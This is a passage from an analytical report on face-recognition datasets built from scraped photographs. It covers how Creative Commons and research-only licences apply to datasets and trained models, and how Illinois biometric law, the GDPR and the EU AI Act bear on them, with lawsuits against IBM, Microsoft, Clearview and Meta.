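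Creative Commons has since become blunter about what its licences cannot do. In guidance on AI training, Creative Commons (2025) wrote that copyright law often permits such training, so a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent it. In *Update on CC Signals* (2026), the organisation concedes that people often read the presence of a licence as permission for AI use, and that this reading follows from the licences' design. It also explains that it will not add a ban on AI training because the licences deliberately exclude restrictions on anything outside copyright. A photographer who adds such a restriction may no longer call the result a Creative Commons licence.

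In September 2026, Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* still advised creators to share under the most flexible licence that suits their purpose. According to its *CC License Guidance*, the only sure way to prevent all AI use of a work is not to share it. The organisation is also developing CC Signals, a way for creators to state when and how AI developers may use their work. A test version of the first legal tool is due in early 2027, according to *cc signals*. The people Creative Commons consulted had told it that preferences without enforcement would not shift much power. CC Signals would also record the preference of the photographer, not of the person pictured, who would depend on the photographer to object for them.

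### One honeymoon photograph

Harvey reports that Brett Gaylor, a Canadian filmmaker, found pictures from his honeymoon in MegaFace and made a film about it. Every photograph in MegaFace came from Flickr in the same way, so one of Gaylor's can serve as an example.

Harvey (2021) recounts in *MegaFace* that Flickr promoted Creative Commons licences from 2004, its first year, featured licensed pictures on its home page, and later offered unlimited free hosting for them. Some users may therefore have chosen a licence for the storage or the audience, without thinking about research.

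In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released the Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons 100 Million dataset, known as YFCC100M. Its makers included people from Yahoo Labs, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. The dataset lists 99.2 million photos and 800,000 videos. The download is a 12.5-gigabyte compressed text file with no pictures, which gives each item's web address, licence, username, date, tags, camera and sometimes location. At this stage, anyone using the dataset could therefore have credited Gaylor and followed his conditions.

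David Shamma, who helped build the dataset at Yahoo, told CBS News that academics had been scraping data wherever they could get it, on the principle of "no harm, no foul". He and his colleagues saw a chance to give them many licensed images instead. This was an improvement on using unlicensed pictures, but the makers oversold the dataset when they called it "free and legal to use" in their paper. A computing journal's headline changed this to "free and legal for all", which could not be true of pictures whose licences barred commercial use.

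The University of Washington team built MegaFace from photographs in Yahoo's YFCC100M. They ran a face detector on the photographs, recorded a box around each face and the positions of 68 points on it, and distributed the originals along with close crops. The image files totalled 855 gigabytes. For each picture, researchers received these coordinates and the image file's Flickr address, but not the licence or the photographer's name. YFCC100M included both, so the team either lost them or left them out when building MegaFace.

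Harvey checked Flickr's records for the licences on MegaFace's 3,311,471 photographs. Of these, 2,284,369 (69%) had licences that ruled out commercial use, and 1,027,102 (31%) had licences that allowed it. All the licences required attribution, but neither MegaFace nor the research projects that used it gave any. Creative Commons accepts that, for datasets, a link to a page with the attribution details may be enough. MegaFace's links, however, lead only to the image, so a user would have to look up the photographer separately.

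Harvey estimates that each commercial use of the dataset would amount to 3,311,471 violations if anyone enforced the licences. That seems too simple, because the duty to give credit arises from sharing pictures, so it fell on the university and not on a company that only tested its software on them. The company's problem would have been the 69% of pictures whose licences barred commercial use. Either party could also have argued fair use, though the legal news site Above the Law notes that an exception for a research dataset does not automatically extend to a company that later builds a product on it.

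Even for the 69%, it is unclear whether the NC condition was broken. The condition bars uses primarily intended for commercial advantage and allows NC pictures to be passed on under NC terms, so a university that released them for research probably complied. But MegaFace's makers introduced it partly to help people decide which algorithm "to implement or buy", and companies advertised their scores on it. These uses are much harder to call non-commercial. Those who downloaded or requested the data included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, TikTok's parent company ByteDance, Europol, the Turkish police and the head of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces.

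If the team had credited every photographer and refused every company, the people in the photographs would have benefited from the refusals but not from the credits. The credits might even have harmed them, because a photographer's name can help identify the person pictured, especially in self-portraits and family albums. Harvey argues that a face dataset must therefore break either the licence or biometric law. That is too strong as a general rule, since the name credited is the photographer's, but the licence's terms can conflict with the privacy of the person pictured.

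Later teams built on the same pictures. DiveFace, a 2019 selection of 139,677 images from MegaFace, consists mostly of photographs under the strictest of the six licences, which forbids commercial use and sharing adaptations. FairFace, also from 2019, took most of its 108,501 images from YFCC100M and labelled them by race, gender and age. Its paper describes the source as something researchers can freely share, and its makers distributed the images without licence details. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, then built FairFace into its software, so programmers could load it without seeing any terms. The company removed access within hours of hearing about the problem.

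### FFHQ and the case for filtering by licence

Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) is harder to criticise. NVIDIA researchers made it in 2018 to train generators of realistic faces. They collected only photographs that were in the public domain or had licences allowing adaptation, which excluded ND pictures. After automatic filtering, they paid online workers to remove statues, paintings and photos of photos. This left 70,000 images, each 1,024 pixels square. NVIDIA supplies the photographer's name, the title, the licence and a link to the Flickr page for each image.

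Harvey criticises the placement of these credits in a 267-megabyte file that crashed a text editor. A searchable web page would be better for photographers, but the licences require only credit that is reasonable in the circumstances, and a data file is a normal place to keep 70,000 names. NVIDIA also lets people search the dataset by Flickr username.

The company also offers to remove pictures, which Creative Commons licences do not require. The photographer must first tag the picture as off limits for computer vision, change its licence, make it private or delete it, and then write to the company. This procedure suits the owner of the Flickr account, but a depicted person who did not upload the picture cannot change its settings, and she must know who uploaded it to search for it.

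There is also little sign that the opt-out offer has had much effect. When Harvey checked, about 5,000 of the 70,000 pictures were no longer active on Flickr, but the FFHQ dataset had not changed since its release. The owners of those pictures may not have minded, or may never have heard of the dataset. NVIDIA did not answer when Harvey asked whether anyone had opted out.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) take a much more favourable view of FFHQ in *Beyond Real Faces*, a review of synthetic face datasets, many of which depend on generators trained on FFHQ. They reason that the photographers agreed to redistribution and modification when they chose their licences, so any ethical and legal claims against the dataset are "significantly less substantial". They call FFHQ a significant step towards using data "acquired with consent".

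This is right for claims by photographers, since a photographer who allowed adaptation can hardly object to a crop. But the review's complaint about CASIA-WebFace, a few sentences earlier, is that its makers gathered the pictures without the consent of the people shown. For FFHQ, the review relies on the photographer's consent instead. If the consent of the people shown is what matters, the two datasets are alike, since nobody asked them in either case. FFHQ also fails the review's own requirement that synthetic data come from no real faces at all or only from consented ones.

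In one respect, the people in FFHQ have a stronger complaint than the actors in CASIA-WebFace, because many people in Flickr albums are private individuals with no public career that might justify the attention. Some are children. The first entry in FFHQ-Aging, a later dataset that adds age and gender labels to the same pictures, is a boy aged two or under. He was too young to have chosen the licence, though his parents may have done so.

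The best defence of FFHQ is that filtering by licence is better than not filtering. It respects one group with a real interest in the pictures, and it records where each picture came from, which anyone would need to know to remove one. FFHQ also does not group its pictures by person, so it is of little direct use for training a face recogniser. One competition for synthetic training data let entrants use generators trained on FFHQ but not on CASIA-WebFace, under a rule based on identity labels rather than licences. NVIDIA says that nobody should use the dataset to develop face recognition, which is hard to reconcile with FFHQ's role in producing synthetic faces for that purpose.

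Borsukiewicz and colleagues are right that a researcher choosing between two collections of strangers' faces does better with the one that has licences, sources and a removal procedure. They also acknowledge that a dataset with explicit consent would be better still. But they are wrong to treat the photographers' agreement as reducing what researchers owe the people pictured.

### Terms from a maker who does not own the pictures

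A laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong released CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs, without any licence from the photographers. The forty labels on each photograph have made the dataset a standard resource for research on faces. The agreement on the download page allows only non-commercial research. Users may not sell or commercially exploit any part of the images or of "derived data", and they may share copies only within one site of their own organisation. The laboratory can end anyone's access at any time. The laboratory also states in the agreement that the images come from the internet and are not its property.

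One way a laboratory can restrict the use of images it does not own is by contract. It can give researchers access to the dataset in return for a promise to follow its terms. The contract binds the people who accept those terms, but not somebody who finds a copy on another website without the agreement attached.

The other basis for a claim is any rights the laboratory itself owns. Its staff produced about eight million labels and chose which pictures to include. Creative Commons explains that copyright can protect the selection and arrangement of a database if they are original enough, but not plain facts, and whether a person is wearing glasses seems to be a plain fact. The European Union has a separate right for makers who invest substantially in a database, but few other countries recognise it, and it generally protects only makers based in the EU. The laboratory's claim against a stranger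 who has a copy is therefore uncertain, and the photographers, who have the best claim, are not involved.

CelebA's ban on commercial use should keep some companies from using the faces of the people in the dataset. Those people cannot enforce the ban, however, because they are not parties to the agreement, and it gives them no say if the laboratory drops the restriction or ignores a breach. The terms also permit every kind of non-commercial research, including research on identifying the people in the images.

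### Whether a restriction reaches the trained model

Publishing a model trained on CelebA does not distribute the photographs, but whether it distributes "derived data" is open to argument. The term could cover the model's parameters, since they are derived from the images just as a crop is, or it could cover only images and labels, since those are the subject of the agreement.

Copyright does not settle whether a dataset's restriction applies to models trained on it. The most plausible case of infringement is a model that has memorised a picture, and according to Creative Commons the only way to find out is to check whether the model's output closely resembles the original. A face recogniser outputs a list of numbers, so there is no picture to compare. Much therefore depends on the wording of the dataset's terms, and many developers publish models without repeating the restriction.

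A group of lawyers and AI researchers proposed the Montreal Data License in 2019. Under the licence, the dataset's maker chooses in advance from a menu of separate permissions for the data, models trained on it, and those models' output. The narrowest training permission, benchmarking, allows the user to train or test a model on the data to measure its performance, but not to keep using the trained model. A research permission allows the user to develop models only for research. With a permission to publish, the user may also give the trained model to others, who must use it only for research. Broader permissions allow a company to use the model internally, sell its output, or sell the model itself.

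Under such a licence, the student would know what she could do with a model trained on CelebA. If the licence had "research" ticked but not "publish", she could train the model for her thesis but not post it online. If it had both ticked, she could post the model, and a company that downloaded it would know that it could not use the model in a product.

The licence thus fixes the vagueness of older terms, but it can't give a licensor rights they don't hold. A laboratory that does not own the photographs can still tick "sell the model", and the resulting terms will be clear but won't bind the photographers. The menu also has no place to record whether the person depicted consented.

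### InsightFace's licence in image generators

Licence terms for trained models affect anyone who uses InsightFace, an open-source project and company whose published research includes ArcFace. In *Enterprise Face & Person AI*, InsightFace reports more than 20 million downloads of its Python package. The code has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but the trained models that make it useful are free only for non-commercial academic research. The company sells commercial licences for the same model packages, such as buffalo_l and antelopev2.

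Image generators use these models to draw a particular person, for example through an add-on called IP-Adapter-FaceID. The user supplies a photograph, and an InsightFace model turns the face into an embedding. The add-on feeds the embedding to the generator together with a text prompt, and the generator draws someone with that face in the scene described. The makers published the code under Apache 2.0, another licence that allows commercial use, but they limit the trained add-on to research. Copies have kept this restriction. In *ip-adapter-faceid*, lucataco offers a version that visitors can run on a hosting site, and repeats that the model is not for commercial use. That version had 30,900 runs, but the notice does not show how many were for research.

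InstantID does a similar job, and its makers first released it under Apache 2.0. In *Unfortunately, this is non commercial usage only and cannot be Apache 2.0*, a user named ostris objected that a tool relying on InsightFace's embeddings could not use that licence. Ostris quoted terms that cover both the annotated training data and "the models trained with these data". The makers agreed and said they planned to switch to a face model with a commercial licence. Another user doubted that they had to, and asked whether they couldn't license their own code and model as they wished.

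Both sides have a point, because the tool depends on InsightFace in two ways. It runs the InsightFace model on every new photograph, and whoever copies and runs that model must follow its licence. The add-on's makers also trained its own parameters to respond to InsightFace's embeddings, but those parameters contain no copy of the model. Whether a restriction on a model extends to a second model that learned from its output is the CelebA question again, one step further from the photographs, and the finished astronaut image is a step further still.

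Other developers take the cautious reading for InsightFace's own files. UniFace, a collection of ready-made face models, tells users not to put six InsightFace files in a commercial product, even though the accompanying code has the MIT licence. *face detect gguf* offers the buffalo models in a different file format, keeps the research-only terms, and points businesses to an alternative under Apache 2.0. The cautious reading is the natural one in these cases because converting a file does not remove its licence.

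A business can find this uncertainty hard to resolve even if it is willing to pay for a licence. In *Commercial authorization request for IP-Adapter-FaceID with licensed InsightFace models*, the developer of a planned image service says it is seeking a commercial licence from InsightFace and asks whether this would also allow commercial use of the add-on. If not, the developer asks whether it may use the open code to train a new add-on from scratch, using only models and datasets with commercial licences. InsightFace can lift the restriction only on its own model, so the first question also needs an answer from the add-on's owner. The second plan avoids the problem, provided the new licences are valid for those models and datasets and for everything they were built from.

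Borsukiewicz and colleagues compare recognisers from InsightFace's public collection. The training sets include CASIA-WebFace, cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, and a combination of MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace with 14.7 million images, which could well include personal photos. InsightFace advertises commercial licences with "full legal compliance", but its sales page mentions no permission from photographers or from the people whose faces trained the models. A customer who buys a licence gets InsightFace's promise not to object, and would have to ask separately what anyone else had agreed to.

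## What biometric and data protection law requires

Biometric and data protection laws give rights directly to the person in a photograph, regardless of who took it or how it is licensed. The most important for face datasets are an Illinois act of 2008 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Both regulate photographs less strictly than the measurements software takes from them, so a dataset maker's duties depend partly on when a picture becomes biometric data.

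### When a photograph becomes biometric data

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, but expressly excludes photographs. A team that stores the wedding guest's picture therefore holds nothing the act protects, but it may create protected data if it measures her face.

Google argued that the exclusion for photographs in the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act should extend to anything derived from a photograph. A federal judge in Illinois rejected this in Rivera v. Google (2017), a case about Google Photos, which allegedly measured the faces in pictures from people's phones and grouped the pictures by person. The act does not limit its coverage to face scans made in person.

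Clayton Zellmer sued Facebook although he had no account, because he appeared in photos that other people had uploaded. To suggest whom to tag, Facebook's software computed an embedding of each face, known in the case as a face signature, and compared it with stored templates of users. Biometric Update reported that Judge James Donato agreed in 2022 with Facebook's owner, Meta, that getting consent from every non-user would be absurd, and that an appeals court disagreed in 2024, holding that the act protects non-users too. Zellmer still lost, because the appeals court decided that a face signature that cannot identify anyone is not a biometric identifier.

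The ruling would help most dataset makers less than it helped Facebook, which had no template of Zellmer. A dataset with identity labels holds several pictures of each person, so there is always something to compare a new embedding with, and in a celebrity dataset a match can lead to a name.

Under the GDPR, a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, even if a number replaces the person's name. Data derived from the photograph is biometric data if it results from "specific technical processing" of the face and allows or confirms the person's unique identification. Computing an embedding normally produces such data. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person, subject to a list of exceptions.

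Training does not clearly fit this definition. A team that trains a recogniser wants it to work on other people and may have no interest in identifying those in the training set, so it can argue that Article 9 does not apply. The argument is weaker for collection. The CASIA-WebFace team ran a recogniser over IMDb galleries to match faces to actors, and a European team doing the same would be identifying people in the ordinary sense.

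### Releases, damages and the right to sue in Illinois

Before a private organisation collects someone's biometric identifier, BIPA requires it to tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and to obtain a written release. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), from a suit over voiceprints, accuses Meta of doing none of this. The rule also covers an organisation that buys an identifier or obtains it in some other way, so on its wording a company that downloads another company's face scans needs releases too.

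The requirement is close to informed consent, but the act gives people no general right to withdraw that consent. Instead, an organisation must publish a schedule for deleting the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person.

People can sue for violations themselves and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is higher. They do not have to show that they were harmed, as Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, explains in a report on another suit against Meta. A dataset maker therefore could not defeat a claim in Illinois by arguing that including a person's face among millions of others does no harm.

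Fortune (2019), in its coverage of the class action against Facebook, described these sums as due each time a company used someone's image without consent. The Illinois Supreme Court counted violations in a similar way in a 2023 case about fingerprint scans, but legislators changed the rule the following year. A person can now recover only once if the same company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. If a company negligently scanned someone's face in 100 pictures, that person could have claimed $100,000 under the old rule but can now claim $1,000.

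Settlement totals can still be large. Loevy lists $650 million over Facebook's tag suggestions and $68.5 million over Instagram. Individual shares are smaller, and Biometric Update mentions cheques for $32.56. Texas also has a biometric law, but only the state's attorney general can sue under it. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that Meta settled a Texas case for $1.4 billion.

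### The Diversity in Faces lawsuits

The IBM project that NBC News reported on in 2019 was called Diversity in Faces. The *Order on Microsoft's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes how IBM made the dataset and what happened to two copies of it.

IBM's researchers wanted to make face recognition fairer, because many systems worked well on light-skinned men and less well on women and people with darker skin. They also wanted to help others check whether their datasets were diverse enough. They took one million photos from YFCC100M, Yahoo's list of Flickr pictures, and applied ten sets of measurements. These included the distances between facial features, the symmetry of the face, skin colour, and predictions of age and gender.

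IBM gave the dataset free to researchers who filled in a questionnaire. The terms allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited attempts to identify the people shown. Michele Merler, one of the makers, said the measurements were purely descriptive and never intended to identify anyone. This purpose was more sympathetic than that of most face datasets, but pursuing it meant measuring people's faces without asking them.

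Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM, FaceFirst, Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2020. Both had uploaded photos to Flickr, including some of themselves. The dataset contained at least 61 of Vance's nearly 19,000 public photos and 24 of Janecyk's 1,669. Janecyk photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names, so he could not have told most of them they were in the dataset.

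Two people working for Microsoft had downloaded the dataset in February 2019. One, a contractor in Washington state, needed pictures for comparing face recognition products, including one that Microsoft was thinking of acquiring. He cropped and resized some of the faces and ran Microsoft's own software on them, but found the photos too low in quality and too unlike passport pictures. The other, a doctoral student interning in New York, was studying how people judge the similarity of faces. She looked through the photos for about half an hour and gave up because there weren't multiple photos of the same person.

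The contractor's request may have breached IBM's terms, because deciding whether to acquire a product is a commercial purpose. He still completed the questionnaire, and IBM sent him the link. Any breach would have been for IBM to pursue, and it played no part in the judgment.

Microsoft won in October 2022, mainly because of where the events behind the claim took place. An Illinois statute applies outside the state only if its text makes that clear, and BIPA's text does not. Vance and Janecyk therefore had to show that the events had "occurred primarily and substantially in Illinois". They pointed out that they lived there and had taken and uploaded their pictures there. They also argued that Microsoft had probably stored encrypted pieces of the dataset in a Chicago data centre.

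Judge James Robart found this insufficient. The rule on written releases concerns obtaining biometric data, so storing it in Chicago afterwards would not count, and both downloads had happened elsewhere. He contrasted the case with those against Facebook and the face search company Clearview AI, where the plaintiffs said the companies themselves had reached into Illinois to collect or scan people's photographs, whereas Microsoft had received a dataset already put together by Flickr's users, Yahoo and IBM.

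The plaintiffs also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that Microsoft had unfairly kept a benefit at their expense. They lost this claim too because they had no evidence that Microsoft had used IBM's measurements or earned anything from them.

Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, summarises the other cases. Amazon won on the same two grounds as Microsoft, and the court also noted that Amazon's employees had not used the dataset to train or improve its products. Google won because of where the events took place and because it had no direct interaction with the plaintiffs. The courts had initially refused to dismiss the suits on geographical grounds, so the companies had to open their records and let lawyers question their staff before they won.

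| Defendant | How the case ended | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Dismissed by agreement | No ruling on consent |
| FaceFirst | Dismissed by agreement | No ruling on consent |
| Microsoft | Judgment for the company, 2022 | Events outside Illinois; no use of the measurements or benefit from them |
| Amazon | Judgment for the company, 2022 | Events outside Illinois; no use of the measurements or of the dataset to improve products |
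| Google | Judgment for the company, 2024 | Events outside Illinois |

### What the judges did not decide about consent

None of the three judgments found that the people pictured had consented, or that their consent was not required. Judge Robart says in a footnote that he does not need to consider Microsoft's specific arguments about the rule on written releases, because he had already decided the claim based on where the events took place.

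It is therefore unclear whether IBM's measurements were legally scans of face geometry. A list of distances between facial features sounds like one, but after Zellmer's case a judge would probably also ask whether the list could identify anybody. IBM was the obvious defendant for testing this question because its researchers took the measurements. However, both the researchers and the servers they used were in New York, so IBM might also have won by arguing that the Illinois law did not apply.

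The embeddings that Microsoft's software computed in the contractor's test may also have been face scans, separate from IBM's. The plaintiffs based their case on IBM's measurements, and the judge recorded it as undisputed that other organisations had done the scanning. A future plaintiff could instead argue that anyone who trains a recogniser on a downloaded dataset scans every face in it again, but would still need a defendant who did so in Illinois.

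These rulings offer considerable protection to a company outside the state that looks at a dataset and discards it. They offer less to a company that trains a product on the pictures, since Microsoft and Amazon won partly because they had neither used the pictures nor benefited from them. Inside Privacy advises companies to check where biometric data came from and whether people consented.

### What the GDPR asks of a dataset's maker

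The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Anyone it covers needs a legal basis for processing a photograph of a recognisable person. That basis can be consent, or a legitimate interest that the depicted person's interests do not outweigh. A public university may be able to rely on its task in the public interest. If Article 9 applies, the organisation also needs one of that article's exceptions.

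Explicit consent is one exception, and a second covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The second exception covers scraped photographs only if the person published the data herself. An actor's portrait on his own website may qualify, but an agency's picture of him on a red carpet does not, and neither does a photo of a wedding guest on a friend's Flickr page. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice required a clear, deliberate choice to make the data available to the general public. Even when the exception applies, it lifts only the ban in Article 9, and the organisation still needs a legal basis. One can also argue that a person who posts a selfie has made the picture public, but not the embedding that somebody later computes from it.

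Article 14 also requires an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person to tell her, normally within a month, who it is, where the data came from, what it will do with them and what rights she has. It need not contact everyone if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the article lists research as a case where this may apply. Whether the effort is disproportionate depends partly on the number of people and the age of the data. The case for an exemption would be strong for WebFace260M, which has four million names, but not for a dataset of a few thousand politicians with office addresses.

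An organisation that relies on this exemption must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information. A public notice is therefore roughly the minimum that the GDPR requires of the organisations it covers.

The GDPR makes further concessions for research, which according to its preamble includes privately funded work. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep them for longer. They may also process biometric data without consent, but only where EU or national law provides for it, with safeguards such as removing names when the research does not need them. German law, for example, allows this if the data are necessary for the research and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A dataset that is lawful in one member state may therefore lack a legal basis in another.

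Researchers can refuse a request for deletion if granting it would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. This is hard to claim for one face among a million. The claim is easier to make for a benchmark, because researchers want to test on exactly the same images as their predecessors, though NVIDIA's offer to remove pictures from FFHQ suggests that dataset makers can accept small changes.

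In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. They would allow some sensitive data to stay in AI training sets if the developer had tried to keep them out. They would also let people confirm their identity with biometric data under their sole control, such as a face template on their own phone. Neither change would obviously help a team that sets out to collect strangers' faces.

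### The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies only when four conditions are all met, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which draws on the Commission's guidelines.

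First, the ban applies only if somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. It covers both the company that sells an AI scraping tool and the customer who runs it, but not scraping without AI. Many crawlers are ordinary programs that follow links and save files, and AI is used only when a detector or recogniser sorts the results. It is debatable whether this two-stage process counts as scraping by an AI system. The act as a whole exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research.

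Second, the system must create or expand a facial recognition database. The guidelines define a database as any collection organised for rapid search and retrieval by computer. It qualifies if it can be used for facial recognition, even if that is not its only purpose.

The third condition is that the scraping is untargeted, meaning that the tool collects as much as it can without focusing on particular people. Collecting pictures of specific individuals or a group defined in advance is targeted and falls outside the ban. Makers of celebrity datasets start from a list of names, so they could argue that their scraping was targeted. That argument is plausible for the 2,622 people in VGGFace, but a list of four million names is hard to distinguish from an attempt to collect everybody.

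Every scraped dataset meets the last condition, that the images come from the internet or security cameras, but FERET and other collections from photo sessions do not.

The ban generally does not cover scraping solely to train a model. The guidelines exclude systems that harvest faces to build models for generating pictures of fictitious people. They also exclude collections used only to train or test models, provided that the people in them are not identified. FFHQ fits these exclusions well because it has no identity labels and is mainly used to train generators. MS-Celeb-1M fits them badly because each person in it is linked to a name through a database key, and its makers set the task of recognising those people.

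The GDPR still applies to photographs in a collection that falls outside the ban, so the collection may still be unlawful. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a developer who scrapes faces to train a generator may have to comply with both copyright and data protection law. A newer ban in the AI Act, which the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026), restricts certain systems that make sexual images of people. It covers what those systems produce and does not give people control over the use of their photographs in training.

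The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 5(1)(e) does not seem to prohibit the police from using databases built by scraping before the ban began. On the same reading, the article would not stop a researcher from downloading an old celebrity dataset.

### Clearview AI's database and a training set

Clearview AI shows what the legislators had in mind. The company scraped billions of face images from social media and other websites, computed an embedding for each and stored it with a link to the source. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system returns the closest matches and the pages they came from.

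Clearview needs to keep the faces because its service searches them. A developer needs a training set only until the model is trained and can then delete the pictures, and the finished recogniser contains no list of people to search.

A face image dataset differs from a face search database more in how people use the files than in the files themselves. Anyone with a trained recogniser can run it over a celebrity dataset, save the embeddings and have a small searchable database the same day. Clearview's database is more dangerous because it is far larger and includes private people, but little technical work separates the two.

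The Future of Privacy Forum lists GDPR fines against Clearview of €20 million each from the Italian and French regulators in 2022 and €30 million from the Dutch regulator in September 2024. The Italian regulator also banned further collection and ordered the company to erase its data on people in Italy. Between them, the regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for its processing, had used biometric data unlawfully, and had not respected people's rights to see and delete their data. According to the Commission's guidelines, posting a photo on social media is not consent to its inclusion in a facial recognition database.

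Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. It made the same objection in the UK, where a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023 on the ground that Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that UK data protection law covers the company's processing.

In Illinois, Clearview settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022 and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States, as Biometric Update reported. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of the related class actions, which gives the people in the database a claim to 23% of the company's value. This arrangement is unusual, and was necessary because Clearview lacked cash. The settlement pays people for the use of their faces but does not require Clearview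 to ask for their consent.

### The 2026 suits against Meta

The newest cases are about companies that already hold their users' photographs. On 4 September 2026 Francisco Alvarez of Illinois, Jeremy Wahl of California and a child of each sued Meta in a federal court in Illinois. Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), the law firm that announced the suit, alleges that Meta used pictures from Facebook and Instagram to train and test a face recognition system called NameTag and two image generators, Emu and Muse Image.

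NameTag, a feature meant for Meta's smart glasses, would turn a face in front of the wearer into an embedding and compare it with others stored on the wearer's phone. *Wired* had found inactive code for NameTag in the Meta AI app in June, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026). Meta says that the suit has no merit, that it has not released NameTag to consumers, and that it has been open about using people's information to improve its AI. It has also said that it is not building a central face database, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

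The plaintiffs accuse Meta of collecting biometric identifiers without written notice or consent and of failing to publish a policy for deleting them. They also bring claims under California privacy and publicity law. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose picture somebody has uploaded to Facebook or Instagram since September 2021, which would include people without accounts. AV Club reports that they seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

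The claim about NameTag resembles earlier successful cases, because Facebook's tag suggestions also used faceprints. The claim about the generators is more novel. According to Sumsub, the plaintiffs argue that training on faces leaves information about people's identity in a model's parameters. That is plausible for well-known people, as the experiments with Wikipedia names suggest, but much less certain for a child who appears in a few family photos. A court would also have to decide whether parameters that can reproduce a face amount to a scan of its geometry.

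Meta cannot rely on geography as easily as Microsoft did, since it runs a service in Illinois and receives photographs from people there. Its terms of service may not help either, because in February 2026 a judge in another case, over Facebook Messenger, refused to apply the Californian law they specify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026). Apple is in a similar position. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reports that in June the same judge allowed iPhone users to sue as a group over face recognition in the Photos app.

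Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action over training AI models on Facebook and Instagram users' facial data. It is unclear whether this is the suit by Alvarez and Wahl or a similar one, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

Meta argues, among other things, that BIPA exempts it because it has a financial services subsidiary. The act does not apply to financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law, and the law firm Dorsey reports mixed results for defendants who raise this exemption early in a case. Judges have applied it to several universities, including Northwestern and DePaul, because they handle student loans. The exemption could therefore protect an academic dataset maker in Illinois for reasons unrelated to research.

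Meta also argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their specific photographs. In Zellmer's case, non-users similarly had to prove that Meta had scanned their faces, according to Courthouse News Service. This demand is reasonable in principle, since a company should not have to compensate people whose pictures it never used. But only Meta knows which pictures it trained on, and plaintiffs normally gain access to such records only after a judge lets their case proceed. Tests that try to detect whether a model was trained on a particular picture might help, if they are reliable enough for a court.

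Vance and Janecyk could establish which of their pictures were in IBM's dataset because IBM had passed it to other researchers with links to the Flickr photographs. Such a claim is much harder to bring against a company that keeps its training data secret, even if it has used far more photographs.

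## Why withdrawn datasets stay in use

The makers of a face dataset sometimes withdraw it even though no court has ordered them to. In spring 2019, after critical press reports, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, its scraped collection of celebrity pictures, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a collection of video from its campus. Researchers kept using both, mostly through altered copies and trained models that Microsoft and Duke did not control.

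### Two withdrawals in 2019

Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace searched published papers to find out who was using these datasets. The Financial Times followed up on their findings in April 2019 and contacted people in MS-Celeb-1M, who had not known they were in it. One of them, the technology writer Adam Greenfield, said he was "in no sense a public person". Microsoft then deleted the dataset from its website, though accounts differ on whether this was in April or May.

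Microsoft gave two explanations for deleting the data set, according to *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. It said that an employee who had since left had run the site, which was meant for academic purposes, and that "the research challenge is over". Microsoft mentioned consent in neither explanation, and the end of a competition is not a common reason to delete its data. Michael Veale, who studies technology policy, thought Microsoft's lawyers had probably worried about the GDPR's rules on biometric data, but Microsoft said it was not aware of any GDPR implications. The company never said it was responding to criticism, though the timing suggests it was.

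One day in March 2014, eight cameras on Duke University's campus each recorded 85 minutes of video while students walked between classes. The footage contained over two million frames and showed about 2,000 people. The researchers wanted to improve software that follows a person from one camera to the next. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), Duke's ethics board had approved a different study. The team was supposed to film in a "defined indoor space" and give the data only to researchers who asked for it, but it filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. The board investigated after press reports, and Duke closed the site on 25 April 2019.

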